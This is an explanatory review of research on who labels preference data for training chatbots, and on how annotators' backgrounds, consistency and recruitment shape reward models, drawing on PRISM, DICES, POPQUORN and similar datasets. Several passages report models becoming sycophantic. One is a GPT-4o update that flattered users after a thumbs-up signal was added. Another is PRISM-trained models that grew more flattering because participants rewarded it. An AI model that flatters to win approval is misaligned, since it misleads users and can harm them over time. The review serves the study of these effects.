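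Publicity affects who volunteers. English and Spanish dominate the OpenAssistant data, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to promotion by well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community.

The most famous suspected effect of annotators' backgrounds is the word "delve", which ChatGPT became known for overusing. A popular explanation is that annotators from African countries, where the word is more common in formal English, rewarded it. InstructGPT's survey of its annotators gives this little support, since the only African nationality it lists is Zimbabwean, at 5%, or about one person. ChatGPT's later annotators may have been a different group.

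Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human feedback could explain why chatbots overuse certain words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* they identified 21 words that had become more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using chatbots. They found no evidence that the models' architecture or training text explained the overuse. Their tests on models were consistent with a role for human feedback, but participants in an online study seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

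Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), is more conclusive. Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama model to find words that training on feedback may have made more common, then imitated the labelling process with human participants. The participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained some of these words. Human choices can therefore push a model towards particular vocabulary. To blame annotators from one region, researchers would also have to show the same texts to people from different regions and find that their choices differ.

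Some labels may come from a language model rather than a person. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave MTurk workers a summarising task and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46% of them had used a language model. The rate for preference labels could be much lower, because summarising is more tempting to automate than clicking on the better of two answers. Chatbots have also become more capable and more common since the study. Kilcher and colleagues warn that some OpenAssistant volunteers may have used automated tools to enter data. If an annotator lets a chatbot choose, the label would reflect the chatbot's training rather than the preferences of the person described in a demographic survey.

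### Specialists and users

For difficult subjects, developers and researchers now look for experts. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares scoring legal work against a list of criteria with choosing the better of two documents. Some of its annotators came from law firms and took part as pro bono work. Others came through Snorkel AI, a data company that typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. By comparison, Anthropic paid its red-teamers on Upwork $20 an hour in 2022. Lawyers are more likely than laypeople to notice a mistake in a contract, but they are a narrow group by education and income, and their taste in tone or politeness is no more authoritative than anyone else's.

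A product's own users are a much cheaper source of labels. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screen in which ChatGPT asks a user which of two responses they prefer, and they presume that OpenAI trains reward models on the answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, OpenAI wrote that an update to its GPT-4o model had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It believed that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

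When labels come from users' clicks, the annotators are the product's customers, and those who use it often and rate its answers have the most influence. Nobody screens them or gives them instructions. Their advantage over contractors is that they know what they wanted when they asked the question.

### What laboratories disclose

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. One of the review's ten questions was how the developer hires, selects and prepares annotators. The documents mostly covered the form of the task, such as whether people compared or edited answers. They contained little about how the developers chose and trained annotators, or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis also criticised recent documents for not disclosing how developers collect human feedback.

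*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an assessment of research papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, uses a checklist to record whether a paper gives actual figures for annotators' age, gender, nationality, country of residence and education. Ouyang and colleagues give figures for all of these except residence. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, mentions workers on data platforms who select preferred answers and test models, but it gives none of the five figures. A missing figure does not mean that nobody collected the information, as the checklist's instructions point out, but without it outsiders cannot compare the pool of annotators behind a current model with the pools of 2022.

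### When a model does the labelling

In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a language model replaces the annotator and judges answers against written principles. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways instead of listing separate rules. Claude uses this constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

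Coyne's analysis helps to show who has taken over the annotators' role. The people who write the principles put some of their own preferences into them, more than they could with a brief instruction such as "avoid harmfulness". The labelling model then interprets the principles in each case by drawing on the text it was pretrained on. The people who wrote that text become a kind of annotator pool, though nobody recruited them. If the labelling model has been through RLHF, the human annotators from that training also have some influence.

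Developers can also let outsiders write the principles. Coyne describes a variant called collective constitutional AI, in which a group chosen to be representative writes them, but a model still applies them to each pair of answers.

Collecting more labels from the same model adds little of the variety that comes from hiring more people with different backgrounds, because the model mostly repeats the same judgement. To get different preferences, a developer has to change the model or the document it follows.

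## Does it matter whom you ask? What the PRISM dataset found

The laboratories' surveys describe their annotators but don't link each annotator to the answers they preferred, so outsiders can't check whether, say, OpenAI's Filipino contractors preferred different answers from its American ones. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) makes that kind of comparison possible because it links every score to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

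### Who took part and what they did

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and paid them £9 an hour. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. All filled in a survey about themselves and about how an AI should behave, and 1,396 then talked to chatbots.

Each participant was asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four models, drawn at random from 21, replied. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, giving two replies per turn. The comparison about South Africa's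 president that Liu and colleagues reproduce must come from an opening turn, because only opening turns compared replies from different models. PRISM has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

Participants got no guidelines on what makes a good reply, whereas OpenAI's contractors had detailed instructions. The 21 models included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and several sizes of Llama 2. Developers replaced all of them long ago, so PRISM's rankings don't show how today's chatbots compare. The rankings are still of interest because of how much they change when different people are asked.

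Prolific supplied samples of 386 people in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The match was imperfect, and the American sample had too many White and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues later drew smaller subsets that fit the census better, with 230 Americans and 243 Britons. Elsewhere they set quotas by country, so that countries with many active workers would not crowd out their neighbours.

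Quotas can only be filled by people in the sampling frame. Kirk and colleagues wanted fluent English speakers who lived in the country of their birth. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, and only 32 were available for the Asian recruitment round. The finished sample is 65% White, 59% university-educated and heavily weighted towards Western countries. It is still much broader than the annotator pools used for InstructGPT or Anthropic's early models.

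### Agreement about facts, disagreement about values

Before the conversations, participants rated how important eight qualities were in an AI language model, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that the survey shuffled the qualities for each person, so the differences in ratings are unlikely to come from a quality's place in the list.

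| "It is important that an AI language model…" | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| is helpful and relevant | 89 | 14 |
| is factual and informative | 89 | 16 |
| writes well and coherently | 87 | 16 |
| is safe | 80 | 25 |
| summarises several viewpoints | 76 | 20 |
| is creative and inspiring | 70 | 22 |
| learns from and adapts to the user | 68 | 25 |
| reflects the user's values or culture | 54 | 26 |

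Nearly all participants wanted helpful, factual and fluent answers. Their ratings of whether an AI should reflect their own values formed roughly a bell curve around the middle of the scale. That item measures disagreement about whether annotators' values should count, which is separate from disagreement about the values themselves. The free-text comments show both kinds of disagreement. Many people asked for neutrality, one wanted sensitivity to indigenous views, and another wanted the AI to "reflect Western cultural norms".

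People who want the same general qualities can still disagree about particular replies. Two people who both want facts, for example, can disagree about whether a reply is factual. Kirk and colleagues also found only weak correlations between how important people said a quality was in the survey and how they rated it in their conversations. This could be because people don't know what they will reward, or because the quality seldom came up. Safety, for example, hardly matters in a conversation about recipes.

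### Who raises which topics

The choice of participants affects the prompts as well as the scores. Kirk and colleagues used clustering software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, leaving about 30% unassigned. For each topic, they estimated how a participant's chance of raising it varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, holding the type of conversation fixed.

Each coefficient in this analysis compares one group with a reference group on one topic, such as women with men on gender and LGBTQ+ issues. Of the 638 identity coefficients, 73 (11%) were statistically significant at the 99% level. Chance alone would produce about six, so people's backgrounds have some influence. But the influence is small, since identity and conversation type together explained on average only 3% of the variation in whether a message belonged to a topic.

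Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than people under 25 did. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from almost every other region. Some differences have several possible sources. The Middle Eastern group raised the Israel–Palestine conflict unusually often, but 94% of that group came from Israel and 57% were Jewish, so nationality and religion are hard to separate. The war in Gaza may also have contributed, since the conversations took place during it, in November and December 2023.

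*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) points out that the person who starts a PRISM conversation also rates it. Two groups may therefore give a model different scores because they asked it different things. To avoid this problem, Kirk and colleagues looked for people who happened to ask the same thing. In one set, 14 participants, half of them religious and half not, all asked whether God exists.

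In 40 cases, at least two people had scored exactly the same reply to the same message, and their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When Flan-T5-XXL answered the question about God with just "yes", three people gave it 71, 17 and 17. When two models gave one person identical replies, that person's scores differed by about 6 points on average, so inconsistent scoring by individuals explains little of the gap between people.

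The evidence is limited, though. Many of the 40 cases were greetings, and identical replies are easy to score alike when they appear side by side. Some of the 35 points may also reflect how people use the scale. If one person scores every reply 20 points lower than another does, they still rank the replies in the same order, and a reward model trained on comparisons would learn the same thing from both.

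### How the rankings move

Kirk and colleagues next asked whether different people prefer different models. They used only the opening turns from 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation, and counted scores within five points of each other as a tie.

Their ranking method, Pairwise Rank Centrality, is a random walk among the models. At each step the walk picks a rival of the current model at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of their contests that the rival won. A model's score is the fraction of time the walk spends there in the long run. If one of two models wins 60% of their contests, its score is 0.6. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, where 60% of the labels come from group G, the walk would spend 46% of its time at B, 43% at A and 11% at C. B narrowly comes first, and it also comes first under the Borda count.

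The rankings of the 21 models changed with the participants' region of birth. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall. The smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places among people from Asia, and Mistral 7B gained seven among people from Africa.

The larger moves in the rankings don't show what people across Asia and Africa prefer. PRISM's Asian group has 60 people, at most 18 of whom lived in Asia. Of the 118 people in the African group, 91 were born in South Africa. Groups of this size also produce noisy rankings. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole sample, support for the top ten models was fairly even, and almost any of them could end up near the top.

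A rough calculation gives only about 14 comparisons between any two models in a sample of 100 participants. If people like the two models equally, the share of comparisons that one of them wins has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 4 in the full data, where each pair is compared about 168 times. Combining a model's results against 20 others makes the ranking somewhat more reliable, but in a group of 60, chance can still change the order of the models in the middle. The American result is more convincing because it comes from a group of 338.

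A company's pool of 30 or 40 annotators is smaller than any of these samples, though each annotator labels far more. All those labels give a good picture of what those people prefer, but they don't reduce the sampling error that comes from having hired them rather than another 40.

The rankings also changed with the conversation topic. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. One region's ranking could therefore differ from another's because its people like different answers, or because they talk about different things.

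The same difficulty affects a comparison with Chatbot Arena, the public voting site. Kirk and colleagues compared the 14 models that appear in both datasets and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, while open models such as Zephyr did better. The voters were different, but Arena users also ask more about coding and other tasks. Kirk and colleagues suspected that style mattered too. In PRISM, refusals scored about 9 points lower, and each extra 100 characters raised a reply's score by nearly 3 points. Length, refusals and the other features they tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so most of the gap between the two datasets remains unexplained.

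### When one group chooses for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used the American and British samples to simulate a small group picking the one model that a whole population must use. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random and chose the model those people rated highest on average. They then checked how well that model suited everyone in the sample and, separately, women and non-binary people, non-White people, and people under 45. In other runs, they drew 100 people who were all men, all White, or all aged 45 and over.

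Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 American men also did worse for the American sample as a whole than representative groups of 100. The representative groups were at least as likely to reach any given level of average satisfaction.

More surprisingly, groups of 100 White Americans appeared to choose better for the average American participant than representative groups did, but their choices left non-White participants worse off.

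An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 75% of a population is White, and that White people rate model X 6 points above model Y on average, while everyone else rates it 6 points below. Across the whole population, X leads by 3 points. If individual opinions vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, a random group of 100 White people will pick X about 98% of the time, while a representative group of 100 will pick it only about 84% of the time. The all-White group picks the population's favourite more reliably because it excludes the people who disagree. The model those people prefer, Y, then wins about 2% of the time instead of 16%.

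So a developer who judges a pool only by average satisfaction could conclude that excluding a minority improves it. Kirk and colleagues did not show that this mechanism explains their result, and they warn that noise in such small groups could have caused some of the differences. With 21 models to choose from, two small groups will often have different favourites by chance, and the simulation treats those favourites as real preferences.

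No model was the top choice of a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model was the top choice in 45% of the conversations in which it appeared. It usually competed against three others, so chance would give about 25%. Its share would be lower if it competed against all 20 rivals at once.

This simulation comes close to testing what happens when the annotator pool changes, but it doesn't train any models. Kirk and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train models on feedback from different groups, which was beyond the scope of their work. Choosing among finished models could exaggerate the effect of the pool, because a slight shift in opinion can change which model wins, whereas in training it might move the scores only a little. It could also understate the effect, because developers had already shaped the behaviour of all 21 models, and a group whose preferred style was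 missing from the list couldn't choose it. The simulation also can't separate a group's taste from the topics it asks about, since a group may favour a model only because it handles that group's questions well.

### What others have found in the same data

PRISM has since become widely used. Some researchers have trained on reweighted versions of it, and others have audited reward models against it, as in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025).

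*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used a text classifier to measure qualities such as reasoning, compassion and toxicity in PRISM's replies. Well-reasoned, nuanced replies scored highest, and replies with personal stories tended to score low. The preferences for compassion, respect and shared outlook were much the same across gender, age and ethnicity. Preferences differed most clearly by whether people wanted AI to reflect their values. Those who did gave less credit for reasoning, and more for curiosity, than those who did not.

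The PRISM data also showed that the form of the label can change what a reward model learns. Toxic replies got lower scores on average, but in controversial conversations they were more likely to be the top-scored reply. Standard reward-model training uses only which reply won, so a model could learn some preference for toxic replies from people who, on average, scored them lower.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used a language model to summarise the choices of two PRISM groups as written principles. One group strongly favoured concise replies, while the principles for the other often described a preference for more detail. The samples were too small to test the principles on new choices, so the principles describe these groups' past choices and may not predict future ones.

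### PRISM-X: training on the pool and asking the same people

In September 2025, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited the original participants back for *PRISM-X*, and 530 people from 52 countries returned. The researchers had used the 2023 data to train two versions of a small Llama 3.1 model. One learned from everyone's pooled preferences, using DPO, and the other also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Without knowing which model was which, participants compared these two with the original Llama model and with a version whose prompt included a written description of the participant.

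| Model | Chosen as best first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, adjusted to the person | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled PRISM data | 28.5% |
| Original Llama | 22.0% |
| Llama with a description of the person | 17.7% |

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the model based on their pooled preferences 4.3 points above the original. They rated the version adjusted to each individual 5.8 points above the original, so the adjustment added little. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that people share much of what they like. If participants' preferences had conflicted sharply, pooling them should have produced a compromise that served few people well.

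The small margin may have other causes. Most participants had supplied only about six conversations each, which is not much to learn a person's tastes from. The pooled model may also have picked up some individual tastes by learning what people who ask certain kinds of questions tend to like. Kirk and colleagues raise this possibility, since returning participants may well have asked about the same things as before.

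Length accounts for much of the pooled model's success. Its first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original Llama, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the extra length would raise the odds by about 25%, which is most of the pooled model's 31% advantage. The version adjusted to the individual kept a significant lead after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length.

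The experiment also did not compare the diverse pool with another pool. It compared the pooled model with the original Llama, which had already gone through Meta's own preference training. The pooled model had therefore received additional training as well as learning different people's preferences, so its success does not show that a diverse pool is better than a narrow one of the same size.

Both PRISM-trained models became more flattering and acted more like a friend, and participants rewarded these traits. Kirk and colleagues worry that this could harm users over time. Recruiting a more varied pool of participants would not solve that problem if people everywhere enjoy flattery.

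Participants' stated preferences were fairly stable. The share of returning participants who used AI daily rose from 5% to 32% in two years, but 92% agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. An annotator pool's stated preferences may therefore go out of date more slowly than the models it rates.

Kirk and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which simulated each person from their profile. Given the person's actual conversations, it ranked the four models in the same overall order as the participants did, except that it swapped the top two. But it picked the individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its topics were far less varied. It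 tended to discuss remote work and universal basic income, but not abortion, immigration or the Israel–Palestine conflict, which the human participants did discuss.

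## How much of the disagreement follows demographic lines?

Two annotators may score the same answer differently because their groups have different average views, because people within a group also disagree, or because one of them is inconsistent and would have given another score on another day. PRISM's rankings varied somewhat with participants' region of birth, but a developer who balances a pool by age, gender or country needs to know how much of the disagreement those categories explain.

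### A real gap can explain very little

Suppose people use a 100-point scale to say which of two answers they prefer, where a score above 50 favours answer A and a score below 50 favours B. Older people average 55, younger people average 45, and the pool has equal numbers of each. Within each group, people's settled opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each person's answers also vary around their own settled opinion, with a standard deviation of 10.

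If these sources are independent, their variances add up:

$$\underbrace{5^2}_{\text{age group}} + \underbrace{20^2}_{\text{individual}} + \underbrace{10^2}_{\text{inconsistency}} = 25 + 400 + 100 = 525$$

The first term is $5^2$ because each group's average lies five points from the overall average of 50. Age accounts for just under 5% of the variance, differences between individuals for 76%, and inconsistency for 19%. If you picked one older and one younger person at random, the older person would give the higher score only 62% of the time. But if you averaged the scores of 100 people from each group, the older group would have the higher average 99.9% of the time.

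Even this small share can change which response a reward model scores higher. About 59% of older people would choose A, but only 41% of younger people would. A reward model that can give each response any score would put A 0.36 points ahead if trained on the older group, and B ahead by the same amount if trained on the younger group. The order changes because opinion is so closely divided. If the two groups had averaged 85 and 75, both would have clearly favoured A.

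Annotators' demographics often explain little of the variation in real labels. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets of subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic. The annotators' recorded characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in labels, depending on the dataset. The calculation ignored combinations of characteristics, so it may understate their influence. Characteristics of the same kinds explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, so background can be a strong predictor when opinion has split along group lines.

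Across the ten datasets, roughly 25 to 70% of the variance came from neither the text nor the annotators' recorded characteristics. This remainder includes both lasting differences between annotators and inconsistency in each annotator's own answers. To separate the two, researchers need annotator IDs and have to ask the same person to label the same item again. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the available datasets do not reliably include those IDs.

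### Where groups do differ

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a large collection of safety ratings. In one part, 123 Americans rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 from several racial and age groups. Because everyone rated the same conversations, differences between the groups' ratings cannot come from the topics each group brought up, as they can in PRISM.

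In one conversation, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) chose this example for *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* because it shows a large gap, so it is weak evidence of the typical difference. Each rater also counts for about four percentage points in groups this small.

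The main analysis covered 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India, using statistical models in which the effect of one characteristic can depend on another. Race and gender interacted strongly, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women, and the effects of race also varied with how harmful the conversation was. A pool of raters could therefore match the population on race and on gender separately and still have the wrong mix of views. But some of the combined groups were tiny. Only 10 raters were Indigenous, for example, so the findings about them are quite uncertain.

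Professional role made a difference too. The majority of raters disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these, the experts judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying company policy more than personal taste. A developer who switches from the public to such experts changes many labels, even if the two pools match on age, race and gender.

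The POPQUORN dataset shows smaller but more typical gaps. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 262 Americans to rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. The raters were recruited through Prolific to match the US population by sex, age and race. With the comment and raters' other characteristics held fixed, Black raters rated comments 0.29 points higher on average than White raters, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

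Those gaps are modest on a five-point scale, and raters agreed with each other only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Hu and Collier calculated that raters' characteristics explained 2.9% of the variance in these ratings. The statistical model used to estimate the gaps also did not account for each person rating about 50 comments, so the gaps are probably less certain than the published error margins suggest.

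Demographic groups can differ in accuracy as well as in taste. In another POPQUORN task, people read a passage and marked the answer to a question, and those with graduate degrees did slightly better than those who had only finished high school. If a reward model learns different things from two such groups, the reason may be that one group made more mistakes.

### People vary more than the answers they are shown

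The largest of these surveys suggests that nationality, too, is a rough guide to what someone will prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) worked with the polling company YouGov to survey about 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four replies to each.

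The researchers wrote or edited three of the replies so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. The fourth was a default reply from Meta's Llama model. Most requests tested one of two dimensions that political scientists drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Within every country, many people leaned towards each of the four combinations of these values, though the largest cluster was near the middle.

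The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and let them write freely. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive sides of the two dimensions. Only 41% of people scored as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models. People chose from replies designed to differ, while the models' replies were unconstrained. If the requests were split evenly, each person's position on one dimension also rests on only about seven choices, so chance alone would spread people out more than the models, whose scores average over more requests. But chance does not explain why nearly all the models leaned the same way.

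That shared leaning affects what a reward model can learn from a pool of annotators. Suppose half the annotators want a condolence message to mention faith and half do not. If all four candidate replies are secular, the annotators can choose only on length or tone, and the disagreement will not appear in their labels. A developer could then conclude that the two halves have the same preferences. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from one model in the usual way, the set included a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write the four replies together, with diverse values, raised this to 60%.

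They used this method to build Community Alignment, a separate dataset with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement on a single prompt, which PRISM rarely allows.

### Can demographics predict what an individual will choose?

Another way to test how much demographics matter is to train a model to predict each annotator's labels, then check whether adding the annotator's background improves its predictions. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions, mainly because they set up this test differently.

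In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans to test whether annotators' demographic groups help a model predict their labels. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned from that person's own labels. They then added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, grouping people by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, one characteristic at a time. As a control, they also assigned people to groups at random. Adding the real groups did not significantly improve predictions over either the basic model or the model with random groups.

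The ecological fallacy in the title is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Knowing someone's age may add little if a model already has their past labels, so the result doesn't show that age has no effect on labels. The researchers also cautioned that single characteristics might be too coarse.

Two years later, some of the same researchers tested combinations of characteristics. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model to predict individual annotators' ratings in five datasets, including DICES and parts of POPQUORN, with 2,614 American annotators in all. The predictions were more accurate when the model received an annotator's age, gender, race and education. They were more accurate still when it received only an arbitrary ID number for each person, and adding demographics to the ID made no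 substantial difference.

Demographics helped mostly with annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. Such a combination works like an ID number. If a dataset has only one Asian woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree, the model can learn that person's habits without learning anything about similar people. When the researchers tested the model on new annotators, demographics gave a negligible improvement.

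*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, by Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion using data from the same toxicity dataset. Their model combined eight characteristics, including political ideology, income and the importance of religion. It reached an F1 score of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) They argue that the 2023 experiment found no benefit because each output layer had too few labels to learn from, often about 20.

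Their criticism of the earlier design is plausible, but their own comparison has a similar weakness. One of their baselines had the same separate output layers, so it may have done badly for the same reason. Their only other baseline without demographics was trained on majority votes rather than individual labels. Their counts also imply that about two thirds of the annotators in the toxicity test had appeared in the training data. With eight characteristics, many combinations could again have identified individual annotators, as ID numbers would.

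| Study | Information about annotators | Annotators in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Own past labels, plus one characteristic | Already seen | No significant gain |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Four characteristics | New | Negligible gain |
| Zhang and Çöltekin | Eight characteristics | About two thirds already seen | Large gain over a weak baseline |
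| Cai and Zafarani | Several characteristics | New | Gain depends on the data and model |

The last row comes from *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, in which Cai and Zafarani (2026) tried to explain the conflict. They randomly split a hate speech dataset into training and test data 1,400 times, with no annotator in both. Demographic information helped most when training annotators mostly agreed but test annotators often disagreed. More training data also helped, as did more test annotators whose combination of characteristics had appeared in training.

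Cai and Zafarani measured the effect of demographics with AUC, the percentage of the time that a model ranks a random hateful comment above a random harmless one. In four tests with different data splits and models, adding annotators' demographics changed AUC by between −0.01 and +1.28 points. Shuffling the demographics among annotators removed the largest gain, so the model had learned something about real groups, but that gain was small, from 64.73 to 66.01.

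On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, the best version of their own method gained over 4 points, so the answer depends on the task as well as the design. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) also found that a model built around demographic groups did well on offensiveness and toxicity. However, between 40 and 92% of their test annotators had appeared in training, so their results are weaker evidence about new people. The demographic signal in DICES was weak, despite large gaps on particular conversations.

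The tests on new people matter most for someone recruiting annotators, because the recruits haven't labeled anything yet. Those tests suggest that demographics usually do little to predict an individual's choices, but they don't rule out group differences large enough to affect a reward model. In the invented example, knowing someone's age raises the chance of guessing their choice correctly from 50% to only 59%, yet replacing one age group with the other changes which option wins.

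### When one person's answers conflict

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone in the pool had the same background, because people don't always score consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of very similar exchanges scored by the same PRISM participant. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The average inconsistency is smaller. Kirk and colleagues found a difference of about 6 points when one person scored identical replies.

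Wording can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. For three requests that were each worded in two ways, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100, but rated a more technical version as 0.

To estimate the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators, the researchers gave each annotator an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The paper describes this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

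They then repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the two counts. If so, removing inconsistent annotators alone changes fewer verdicts than that figure suggests.

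The inconsistency score measures how much a person's ratings vary across different requests on one theme, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. It doesn't test whether they answer the same question the same way twice. Someone who rates every request about weapons as 100 would therefore look more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones. The filter may favour strict annotators partly because of how it defines consistency.

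Demographics, ideology and personality explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were. A developer who applied this filter could therefore end up with a pool that had the same age, gender and ethnic make-up as before but stricter views on harm, and a report on the pool's demographics would not show the change.

### What should count as a pool's composition?

Demographic shares are an especially unreliable description of a small pool. Suppose a company hires 40 people from the invented population of older and younger people. Raising the share of older people from 50% to 70% would increase the expected average score by 2 points. But the average scores of two pools with exactly 20 older and 20 younger people would differ by more than 2 points about two thirds of the time, because the pools contain different individuals. With thousands of annotators, these chance differences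 would shrink, but the effect of the age shift would remain.

Annotators' attitudes can be at least as informative as their demographics. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. With only the text, their model was off by 0.88 points on average. Adding demographics reduced the error to 0.79, and so did adding answers about people's online habits and views on technology and toxic content. Adding both reduced it to 0.69. Race plus two of the attitude and usage questions predicted ratings about as well as full demographics.

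Some of that improvement may again come from recognising individuals, because nearly every combination of answers in their data was unique to one person. But Kyrychenko and colleagues' analysis of PRISM supports the same conclusion. The clearest differences they found were between people who wanted AI to reflect their values and people who did not.

I would therefore define a pool's composition as the mix of attitudes behind its labels, weighted by how many labels each person gave. Demographic shares only partly track that mix, but they are still worth recording because a developer cannot ask about every relevant attitude in advance. For example, a recruitment survey would be unlikely to ask about lynching, but a pool without Black annotators would probably have judged that conversation differently.

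Surveys of attitudes have limits too, since in PRISM people's stated values only weakly matched how they scored replies. A more direct method would be to give every annotator the same few dozen comparisons, chosen so that the answers express different values, and repeat some of them later. The developer could then see how the pool divides on questions like those in the training data, and how much of that division comes from annotators' inconsistency.

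## Does training on a different pool produce a different model?

Two groups of annotators can give different labels on average and still produce much the same reward model. Testing whether the models differ requires an experiment that changes only the annotators.

Comparing released reward models is a poor substitute for training the same model on different annotator pools. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two released reward models with the same base model agreed with PRISM participants of different religions. The gap in agreement between the best-served and worst-served religious groups was 14.9 percentage points for one model and 9.9 for the other. But the models' developers had used different preference datasets, so the prompts and answers may have differed along with the annotators.

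### One set of answers, six groups of raters

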